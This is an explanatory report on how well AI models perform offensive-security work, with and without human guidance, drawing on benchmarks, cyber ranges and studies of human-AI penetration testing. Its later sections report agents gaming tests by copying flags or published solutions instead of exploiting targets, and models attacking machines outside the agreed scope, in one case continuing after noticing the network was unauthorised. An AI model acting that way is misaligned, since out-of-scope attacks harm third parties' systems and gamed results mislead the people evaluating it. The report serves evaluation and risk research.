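# AI models in offensive security: what they solve with human guidance, and how far they are from full autonomy

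## What do "human guidance" and "full autonomy" mean in offensive security?

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission and so that the owner can repair them. Criminals and state hacking groups use much the same skills without permission. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have tried to get large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do some of this work. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2 papers on the subject from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Products followed, including an autonomous testing service that Amazon put on the market in March 2026, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). It is harder to say how much of the work such systems do alone, partly because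 people use "autonomous" for several different arrangements.

### Weaknesses, tests and intrusions

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The definition in the *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, covers procedures and internal controls as well as software, so a help desk that resets passwords for any caller has a vulnerability. An exploit is the code or series of actions that puts a vulnerability to use. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so there is usually no fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2016) adds in its glossary that antivirus companies do not know about it either.

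In an intrusion, the attacker finds out what the target has exposed to the outside, looks for a weakness there and uses it to gain a foothold, a first position inside the network. From there, the attacker acquires wider permissions, moves to other machines and eventually reaches the data or control they were after. He et al. list the matching phases of an authorised test as reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement and reporting. The order is loose in practice, because something the attacker finds late on one machine can mean starting again on another.

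The NCSC's *Advent Glossary* (2018) defines a penetration test as an authorised test that looks for weaknesses so that someone can fix them. It goes further than a vulnerability assessment, which is usually an automatic scan that lists weaknesses without exploiting them. The client and the tester agree on a scope, meaning the machines the tester may touch.

Researchers seldom test models on a real company's network, so most of the evidence comes from two kinds of substitute. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, a self-contained puzzle with a hidden string of text, the flag, which the player can reach only by finding and exploiting a weakness. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test for models, consists of 40 CTFs from four competitions. A program compares the player's answer with the right one, so nobody has to judge the result. Penetration testers have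 no such automatic check. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have to choose which leads to follow, decide whether the evidence supports a finding and stay within the test's scope, and that they may not know at the outset what there is to find.

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, come closer to a whole intrusion. The best known in this field is The Last Ones, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to imitate a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The attacker starts with access to the network and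 faces no defenders, so the range leaves out some of the hardest parts of a real attack.

### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model on its own only produces text. In early systems such as PentestGPT, according to He and colleagues, the model proposed actions, and a person had to run the commands and relay the results. An agent is a model that runs in a loop without a person doing these steps. In each round, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model reads its memory and chooses an action, the computer carries it out, and the software adds the result to the memory.

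The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Changing the scaffold can change the score, so a test result reflects both the model and its scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a fuller command terminal and web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the basic scaffold and GPT-4o did worse.

Whether a model succeeds also depends on its token budget. Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text roughly the length of a short word, and testers cap the number used in each attempt to control costs. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security-testing company Irregular raised those caps far above the usual settings. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about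 the same number of percentage points. At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average, little enough that an attacker could pay for many. A model that fails under a small cap may therefore have run out of tokens. AISI acknowledges this in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where it limited every model to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old models with new ones.

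### A scale of human guidance

Human guidance is any help a person gives an AI model during the work. It comes in degrees, like the help one person might give another who is cooking.

| Guidance | What the person does | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted subtasks | Splits the task into small questions, in the right order, before the work begins | A meal kit with numbered bags, already measured |
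| Step-by-step direction | Chooses each next step | Someone reads out the recipe a line at a time while the cook stirs |
| Checkpoints | Approves or corrects at key moments | An experienced cook tastes the sauce twice and says when to take the meat out |
| Goal only | States the aim and the limits, then stays within reach | A host asks for dinner for six, no nuts, and waits in the next room |
| Nobody after the start | Starts the work and leaves | The host gives the same order, goes out, and comes back at eight to whatever is on the table |

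Hinted subtasks are guidance from the test designers. Zhang and colleagues ran models on Cybench with and without them. In the hinted version, the agent answers a series of questions about the challenge, with one submission for each. The answer to the last question is always the flag, so the two scores are comparable. The hints can reveal a lot. In one run on a challenge with a faulty login page, GPT-4o failed to say which file contained the flaw. The next question included the file's name, and the model went on to recover the flag.

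In step-by-step direction, the person chooses what to do, whereas in PentestGPT the model proposed what to do and a person ran the commands. Most professionals who use models now seem to work with checkpoints. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 159 of whom had used language models for it in the past year. Of these users, 69% said they had to step in at key decision points, 18% frequently or continuously, and 13% not at all. Sixty of them mainly worked by stating a goal, a scope and constraints and letting the model plan and act, yet 46 of the 60 still had to intervene at times. These are self-reports from volunteers with a median of three years' practice, but they suggest that "goal only" work often comes to involve checkpoints once it is under way.

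People also intervene in different ways. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues sorted the interventions they observed into six types: approving a proposed action, steering the model to a next step, checking a result, correcting an error, supplying information, and constraining or stopping the work. These require very different amounts of skill, since almost anyone can click to approve an action, but steering the model requires knowing where the attack should go.

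An attack is fully autonomous when a model carries it from a stated goal to its end without help. The autonomy gap is the difference between what the model achieves with human guidance and what it achieves alone under the same conditions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a way to measure something close to this gap in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The tester first runs the agent with no help. If the agent misses a set pass mark, the tester gradually adds help, such as approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The agent's level is the least help it needs to pass. Testing a single agent this way can take five rounds. Comparing Cybench's two versions takes less work, but gives only two points on the scale.

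Feng and colleagues caution that an agent that fails alone but succeeds once a user approves one step carries about the same risk as an agent that needs no approval. A criminal can approve a step as easily as anyone else. The large practical difference is further up the table, between an agent that needs only approval and one that needs an expert.

People also stay involved for reasons unrelated to a model's abilities. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every action. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 85% of respondents would keep a human in the process even if models could do all the technical work, most often to control risk and keep the test within safe limits. An attacker has no client to protect and no agreed scope, so the amount of supervision in professional testing is a poor guide to how much an attacker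 would need.

### Human work before and after the run

The definition of full autonomy leaves out a good deal of human work. People choose the target, build the scaffold, and usually check the output. Many reports of "autonomous" success omit all three tasks.

XBOW's AI system reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site through which firms reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and the company called it fully autonomous, with no need for human input. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined XBOW's own account and found that people had designed the prompts and built and connected the attack tools before the run. Afterwards, the company's security team reviewed the system's roughly 1,060 findings before submitting them, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. The system still did work that had previously taken skilled people, but anyone told only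 that it needed no human input would underestimate the staff required to replicate it.

How much this should count against a claim of autonomy depends on the definition, and published scales disagree. Mayoral-Vilches has six levels and reserves the highest for a system that handles every security task, including repairs, in all conditions, with no chance for a person to veto anything. On that scale, no autonomous system existed in mid-2025. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), published a few months later, placed 39 of 47 offensive research systems at Level 3, the highest level it found in use, and most of those ran without human approval. The two findings are compatible because the survey's systems often worked in closed test environments that researchers had prepared, and the lack of approval during a run is little evidence of how much people did before and after it. Mayoral-Vilches,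 who develops a rival system, also defines the highest level so strictly that no human hacker would meet it, since nobody succeeds in all conditions. For judging threats, it is more useful to ask whether anyone helped during the attack and then list separately what people did before and after.

For example, in AISI's tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, staff built the networks, picked the objective, explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access. An attacker would also have to do some of this, but wouldn't need to build the victim's network.

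### Two meanings of "previously unsolved"

Progress reports often say that a model has solved a "previously unsolved" task, usually meaning that no earlier model had solved it. Every challenge in Cybench came from a competition in which at least one human team had found the flag. Its difficulty is measured by the fastest team's time, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, models without hints solved no challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. All the harder challenges were unsolved in this sense, although people had published solutions to them. The same applies to AISI's expert-level challenges, which AISI says no model could complete before April 2025. It also applies to tasks that models first solved only with a larger token budget, where earlier failures may have been due to the test's budget rather than the model's ability.

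The phrase can also mean that no human or machine had solved the task before. The main example is finding a zero-day in widely used software. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists identifying novel vulnerabilities among the things that agents can now do. Solving such a task is stronger evidence of ability, because the model can't have seen a solution in training.

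Some cases fall in between. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI describes a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it by routes its builders had not planned. That takes more than following a designed route, but it does not show that a skilled human team would have failed. Most of the evidence on guidance and autonomy concerns tasks that models had failed but humans had not.

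### The thesis of late 2025

In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, published in late 2025, Irregular argued that models had become strong on bounded tasks but could not yet carry out a whole intrusion. It said they could now take apart an unfamiliar program, build an exploit or break flawed cryptography at a level where earlier models had scored close to zero on its hardest private tests. In open-ended or noisy environments, they still relied on people to set objectives, orchestrate the work (decide what happens in what order, and with which tools) and correct errors. Irregular did not present this limit as permanent, and warned against relying on it for security.

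In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled and no human help.

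## Which tasks that defeated earlier models can models now solve?

In the second half of 2025, models began to solve security puzzles that earlier models had almost always failed. Each puzzle had a set target, a set goal and an automatic check of the result. Success rates rose most sharply on Irregular's private tests.

### Irregular's hard tier

Experts design each of Irregular's Atomic Tasks to test a single skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a compiled program, analysing a cipher or working out an unfamiliar network protocol (the rules by which machines exchange messages). Models improved steadily on the easy and medium tasks over the 18 months to late 2025. On the hard tasks, they scored close to zero until mid-2025 but reached about 60% by late autumn. A hard task may require combining several vulnerabilities, reconstructing an undocumented protocol or finding the flaw in a novel cipher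 design. Irregular sets the difficulty of these tasks at the level of advanced or expert security researchers.

The 60% score on the hard tasks involved no human help. Irregular labels these scores "unguided". It also wrote that models still relied on people, but that remark concerned whole intrusions.

Models need less guidance on a puzzle partly because its designer has already done some of the work a human guide would do. He and colleagues point out that in a typical CTF, someone has already chosen and isolated the target machine, the player knows it has a vulnerability, and nobody is defending it. They cite an experiment in which agents averaged 0.41 on the separate stages of an attack, but agents working alone finished the whole attack less than 6% of the time.

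The 60% is an average over the most capable models of the time, as is every point on Irregular's curve, so the best model may have scored higher. The tasks stayed the same throughout, but the models and scaffolds changed. Irregular attributes the rise to stronger reasoning, better training data and improved scaffolds and tools, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

Other tests give a rough idea of how much a scaffold can add. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that two weeks of concentrated work on one leading model's scaffold raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. A gain of that size would explain a small part of Irregular's jump. But AISI found that the best scaffolds raised the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, by almost 40%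 in late 2024, so scaffolding could explain more of the jump.

### Cybench and live contests

Public results improved at about the same time. Irregular reports that the top score on Cybench without hints rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models stayed below 25% through late 2024, and the sharp rise came in the second half of 2025.

The comparison is a little uneven. Many scores come from the developers' own reports, some of which used only a subset of the 40 challenges. The curve also uses lowered scores for some older models, because those models had probably seen solutions during training. If newer models had also seen solutions and their scores were not corrected, the rise would look steeper than it was.

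Claude Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" Cybench, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This means the model scores about as high as the benchmark allows, so Cybench can no longer measure much further progress. The highest achievable score can be below 100%, because a benchmark may contain broken or badly worded problems that even a perfect model could solve only by luck.

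Contests with newly written challenges avoid the problem that solutions to older ones may already be public. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live competitions for the research group Palisade Research. In ASIS CTF, one of the hardest of the year, GPT-5 came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, just behind the team then ranked third in the world and just ahead of the one ranked seventh. It came 49th of 474 in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in snakeCTF. It solved ten challenges in total across the three contests, so a team could place in the top tenth without solving most of the challenges.

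One of the ten, called Empties, illustrates their difficulty. The player receives 19 signed messages and the code of a home-made signature scheme, and must recover the secret key. The scheme hides each bit of the key behind random noise, which should flip the bit half the time. In Reworr and colleagues' reconstruction of the solution, the noise flips it only about 42% of the time. The messages yield 760 noisy readings of each bit, so a one in the key should produce about 441 ones, and a zero about 319. Those totals are far enough apart to identify the bit. The hard part is seeing that the readings exist, since the code does not present them in that form.

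Only 32 teams solved the Empties challenge. Their median time was almost six hours, compared with 35 minutes for GPT-5 Pro, though the fastest team took 25 minutes. The teams' times count from when the organisers published the challenge, so they include any time spent on other challenges or asleep.

People took part in these runs by pasting the challenges into ChatGPT or using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When an answer failed, they gave the model the error message, and it corrected itself on the first try. Strictly speaking, this is human guidance, but it requires no knowledge of hacking. Like Irregular, Reworr and colleagues thought at the time that models still needed people to combine separate exploits into a complete attack.

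### AISI's expert tasks

AISI has a longer record, going back to 2023. It sorts its self-contained tasks by the experience a human would need, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sets out the levels. Tasks at the lowest level require a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

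AISI reported that models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023, and that the best models succeeded in about half two years later. It also reported that no model completed an expert task before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. The model had five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

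The 73% is a rough figure. The 70-task version of the suite, which AISI uses for comparisons over time, has only eight expert-level tasks, so solving one more or one fewer would change the expert score by over 12 points. The full suite has 96 tasks. AISI also obtained the figure from an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before its development was complete. Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint, which did better in AISI's cyber tests.

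Other developers have followed within months. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, was released in June 2026 and performed about as well as the strongest models of February 2026 at all four levels of AISI's tasks. In 2025, AISI had found that models with downloadable parameters were six to ten months behind.

### How AISI measures a time horizon

Success rates on a fixed set of tasks are hard to turn into a trend, because they stop at 100%. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI explains the method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

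1. Every task gets a length, the time a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. Each model attempts the tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates, AISI estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This is its 80% horizon.
4. AISI takes the horizons of the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to them. If the horizon is H₀ at the start, then after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time.

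According to AISI, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in the suite. The model itself may need more or less time than that. It could also solve some tasks that take experts much longer, though less reliably, and might fail some short ones, since some things that people do quickly are hard for models.

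In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled about every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the horizon grows almost threefold in a year, and at the second, almost sixfold. The two estimates cover different periods. The first, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, used results going back to early 2023, and AISI called it an upper bound. The second starts in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of the revision may therefore come from leaving out the slower early years.

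The 4.7-month doubling time is based on few models, but removing any one of them changes it little. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The 4.7-month estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from the software engineering results of METR, the non-profit that developed the method.

Two other estimates use the same method on different tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) combines five existing benchmarks. The firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals for its study, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

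| Estimate | Reliability | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes for the best models | about 5 months |
| AISI, late 2025 | 50% | over an hour by mid-2025 | about 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 50% | about 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.7 months since 2024 |

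For mid-2025, at the same 50% reliability, AISI's time horizon estimate is at least ten times that of Peters, who gave models a single attempt at each task. Estimates of the recent doubling time are much closer together, so the pace of improvement is better established than the length of task a model can handle at a given time.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, came out well above AISI's trend, but the present suite can't determine how far above. An 80% horizon is easiest to locate when a model's success rate falls below 80% on the longer tasks, and for these two it hardly falls at all. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't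 calculate a horizon.

Harder tests separate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 better. Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer ones such as ExploitBench, which uses real browser flaws. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. These estimates are quite uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits weaknesses, so the index is a poor guide to how well it finds them.

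### Token caps and ties to developers

The 2.5-million-token cap understates what models can do, probably more so for newer ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper by AISI researchers, analyses ten models' attempts at 71 CTF tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit. Newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on those they could solve. The gains in tasks solved and consistency were largest on the hardest tasks, where a low cap is most likely to cut an attempt short. A trend that AISI measures under a low cap may therefore understate how fast models are improving.

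The software also made these runs easier by reporting whether each flag was right and letting the model try again, much as a contest website does. An attacker sometimes gets equally clear feedback, such as when a password works, but often has to judge success without it.

Much of this evidence also comes from organisations that work with the companies whose models they test. AISI depended on Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. Epoch AI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published their own models' scores on CyScenarioBench, another Irregular test. AISI and Irregular have also worked together, so their results are not fully independent evidence of the same rise. It is unclear which way any bias would run, because a high score makes a model look both more impressive and more dangerous, and a developer may want only the first impression. Irregular's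 late-2025 article used only models that were already public, so others could at least test the same models on their own tasks.

### Did the models already know the answers?

Organisers and players often publish solutions after a contest, and these can end up in a model's training data. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. An agent with web access can also look up the solution.

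*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were already old by the time the paper appeared. The models solved 14.4% of challenges on a benchmark built from contests held between 2017 and 2023, but only 6.3% in five live contests in 2025. Training-data contamination may account for some of that gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

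Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with two of the models, on the old benchmark alone. When they told the models to rely on reasoning and ignore anything remembered about the challenge, the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This drop is at most suggestive, because nobody knows how well a model can follow such an instruction, and the instruction may also discourage it from using legitimate knowledge.

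Web access had a clearer effect. When Lee and colleagues gave the agent a search tool, its success rate on the old benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs, of which 63 involved copying the flag and 8 involved following a published solution. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags, and read the one it needed.

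Contamination can't easily explain all of the improvement in 2025. Irregular wrote its tasks to avoid overlap with public ones and kept them private, and the contests that GPT-5 entered used new challenges. Contamination could still have inflated the scores on Cybench, whose challenges and solutions have been public for years.

### How agents get the flag

A correct flag is weak evidence of an attack unless someone checks how the agent got it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks. They then checked the traces, the step-by-step records of each agent's actions and their results, to see whether the agent had exploited the target before the flag first appeared.

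Two language models from different companies did most of the sorting. Human experts settled the 127 cases in which a flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. Security researchers also re-judged 92 runs without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an agent had carried out a real attack and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had not.

The agents produced 1,056 correct flags. For 72.9% of these, the trace showed an attack on the target. For another 10.9%, the trace showed no attack, but the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning that a person could verify. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Counting only the flags that came from an attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed their ranking.

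In 151 of the cases with unsupported flags, the agent could read the flag without carrying out the intended attack. In only 17 had it recalled the flag or looked it up. In one of those 17, a Cybench challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target machine, so it found the organisers' solution in a public code repository and copied the flag from there. A real intruder would also use an exposed password, but reading one doesn't demonstrate the skill the challenge was meant to test.

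Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags, at 31.0%. If the same share applied to the 82% of November 2025, about 57% would remain, still far above the 10% of early 2024. This estimate is rough because Milner and colleagues used other models and a different set-up. They stopped each attempt once it had cost $3, and under that limit the typical model recovered the flag in 36% of its Cybench runs, whereas Mythos Preview had already solved nearly all of the benchmark.

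Traces also can't reliably show whether an agent worked out an attack or followed a published solution it had memorized, because both leave much the same record. Some of the 72.9% may therefore still depend partly on memorization. Only new or private challenges protect well against this.

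## What does a person add to a model, and a model to a person?

Cybench added subtasks with hints to measure partial progress because models failed so many of its challenges in 2024. The hints did not reliably turn failures into successes. GPT-4o solved five of the 40 challenges without hints and seven with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven without hints and six with them. Differences this small could be due to chance.

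A person working alongside a model can respond to what it is doing, unlike a hint written in advance. Studies of this kind of help seem to conflict. On puzzles, models working alone have often beaten people using models, but in an open-ended test, a model got deeper into a network with human help than it did alone.

### Twenty pairs of testers

Yu and colleagues ran the network test alongside their survey. They matched 40 people in pairs by penetration testing experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use a model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated network, starting with a single address and a list of permitted targets. From outside, they could reach only the outer zone, which offers services to the internet. Three internal zones lay behind a firewall.

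The assisted testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but ran it with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent once on its own, with the same limits on time and targets. Valid findings earned from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated harm, to 8 points, for complete control of a machine.

| | Testers without the model | Testers with the model | Model alone |
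|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Score (mean for the testers) | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Valid findings (mean for the testers) | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs that reached the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Out-of-scope actions, all runs together | 8 | 505 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the model scored higher and had more findings than the tester without it. But the highest score overall, 158, came from a tester without the model, while the best assisted tester scored 135. The unassisted group also found 16 weaknesses that the assisted group missed, 11 of them of high or critical severity.

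Whether people helped the model depends on which measure in the table is used. The model scored slightly higher alone than the average assisted tester did with it, but all 22 of its findings were in the outer zone. Each finding earns points, so an agent can score well by finding many weaknesses at the edge of a network without ever getting inside. The model's main contribution was to get more people past the firewall. Thirteen of the assisted testers got inside, compared with three unassisted testers, and the two groups reached about as many machines once there.

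The model alone was tested in only one run, so its failure to get inside is weak evidence that it performs worse than assisted testers. Seven of the 20 assisted testers also failed. Even if the model alone had their 65% success rate, a single run would fail about a third of the time.

### What the testers did

The logs give better evidence that people made a difference. Of the 13 assisted testers who got inside, 12 entered through a service called GoFinance. The model working alone kept exploring a content-management system, where it found many real weaknesses but no way further in. One assisted tester's attack also stalled on the content-management system. The tester then moved the model to GoFinance, and the model got into the internal network.

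Sometimes people helped simply by not giving up. In one test, the model reported that it had exhausted every route. The tester told it to keep looking and later asked for a broader search, after which the model gained another foothold and reached internal machines. Another tester got a similar report, accepted it and stopped.

Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions in the 20 assisted tests, between 8 and 182 per person. Steering was the most common type, with 544, followed by constraining or stopping the work (243), supplying information (196), approving (193), checking (146) and correcting (40). Some interventions had more than one purpose, so these figures add up to more than 1,131.

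Much of the steering may have needed less skill than the word suggests. After 55% of the steering interventions, the model continued on its existing path. Just over half of all interventions came when the model had paused for an answer, and people often replied by choosing among targets or actions it had proposed. That takes some judgement, but less than finding an opening the model had not proposed.

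Testers who intervened more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This doesn't show that intervening raised the score, since a test that is going well gives the tester more to decide. Of two testers who each used roughly 500 million tokens, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, and the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third scored 126 with 27 interventions but used about three times as many tokens.

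Using the same model also made the testers' approaches more alike. Two unassisted testers got inside by exploiting the network's gateway. No assisted tester did, and only one had the model try, after explicitly directing it there. An organisation that hired several testers who used the same model might therefore get less varied testing than it expected.

### Staying within limits

Of the 20 testers who used the model, 15 acted outside their permitted targets at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked without it. Four of the assisted testers took 87% of their group's 505 out-of-scope actions, and the median per tester was 5.5. The model alone took 73, a higher count than 16 of the 20 assisted testers had. Supervision therefore seems to have reduced the problem in most cases without removing it, though this again compares 20 runs with one.

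Supervision failed in one test when the model proposed testing an out-of-scope network and the tester selected that option from those offered. The model treated the selection as permission. It later identified the network as missing from the original list but continued, citing the earlier approval. A single instruction can also set off actions against many machines, so the person may not see every action. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope in software, for instance by blocking network access to anything outside it.

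The survey of 167 people also supports this. Of those who mainly gave the model a goal and let it plan, 43% named straying from the scope or from safe behaviour as one of their most frequent problems, compared with 6% of those who used it only for small pieces of help. Only 38% of those who answered thought the model could extend an attack from an existing foothold with little or no checking, although most used it for that work. Nearly all the respondents appear to have been in mainland China, so practice elsewhere may differ.

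People also had to check the results. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the assisted testers' findings, compared with about a fifth of the other testers' findings. The assisted group submitted almost three times as many, so the reviewers had far more to read.

These findings come from one network and one fairly weak model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is small, and running it cost about 5% of the roughly $150 that each tester received. The researchers chose it partly because it seldom refused authorised work. A stronger model might need much less guidance, as Claude Mythos Preview's unaided runs through The Last Ones suggest. The experiment is good evidence of what people add to a model of this strength, but not of what they would add to the best ones.

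### A contest with a chat assistant

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour CTF on a university campus, with 17 challenges written for the event. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never played in a CTF before. Participants could use a chat assistant that offered three Claude models. The researchers also ran four autonomous agents with the same models on the same challenges, allowing each agent up to three attempts per challenge under a spending cap.

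The best agent, a commercial system running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points. It would have come second in the contest. It ran for about four hours and cost about $96. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, level with a human team in third place.

The players had access to the same models, so the difference lay in how they used them. Before the contest, most players expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, and many expected to refine its ideas together. In the 2,299 logged messages, players most often pasted in a whole challenge with a bare request to solve it. When the assistant suggested a command, they usually ran it straight away and pasted back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They explicitly rejected a suggested command less than 1% of the time.

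At that point, a person is doing by hand what a scaffold does automatically and more reliably. The challenge author reviewed some of the logs and found that less knowledgeable players left out context the model needed, then spent a long time pursuing a wrong idea with it. Stronger players described what they had noticed and included the relevant error messages. Players with more experience using AI for security succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for those with less. The less experienced players also ran into 91% of the errors caused by the models' safeguards, sometimes because they had phrased a harmless puzzle like a request for private data.

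The contest makes the agents look stronger than they are. Their opponents were mostly students, so second place does not put them among professional teams. The ranking also depends heavily on the scaffold. Running the same Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the Cybench scaffold solved only 3 challenges and scored 900 points. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to tools. The better agents, they say, could install software and use a terminal freely, while the weaker ones had a fixed set of commands. For a model working alone, the gap between scaffolds is therefore almost as wide as the gap between good and bad players.

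People could still help the best agent. Tang and colleagues asked its developers to return to the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching and stepping in. With that help, the agent solved two more, and its score rose to 5,700, enough for first place. On one of the two, the agent had earlier spent its whole budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment lacked. An experienced person told it to read the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code, and the agent did the rest. There was no control run, so another attempt without help might also have solved one of the two. But the missing display and the blocked file were problems with the agent's environment, so it would probably have run into them again.

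### From 2025 chatbots to 2026 agents

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's results from access to a model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers randomly split 157 people below expert level into two halves, one with AI tools and one without. Participants worked through chains of questions that followed an attack from start to finish, covering network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

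The trial found no statistically significant uplift in the share of people who completed a whole chain, but this does not show that the models were useless. On the easiest of the three chains, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. In a trial of this size, such differences could be real or due to chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so a whole-chain measure could hardly have detected any help that people received along the way.

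Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. An attacker using a public chatbot might face the same refusals, so it is fair to include them, but the trial therefore measured less than the models could do without safeguards.

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had had up to eight hours. Solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person supervising mainly dealt with processes that had stopped responding.

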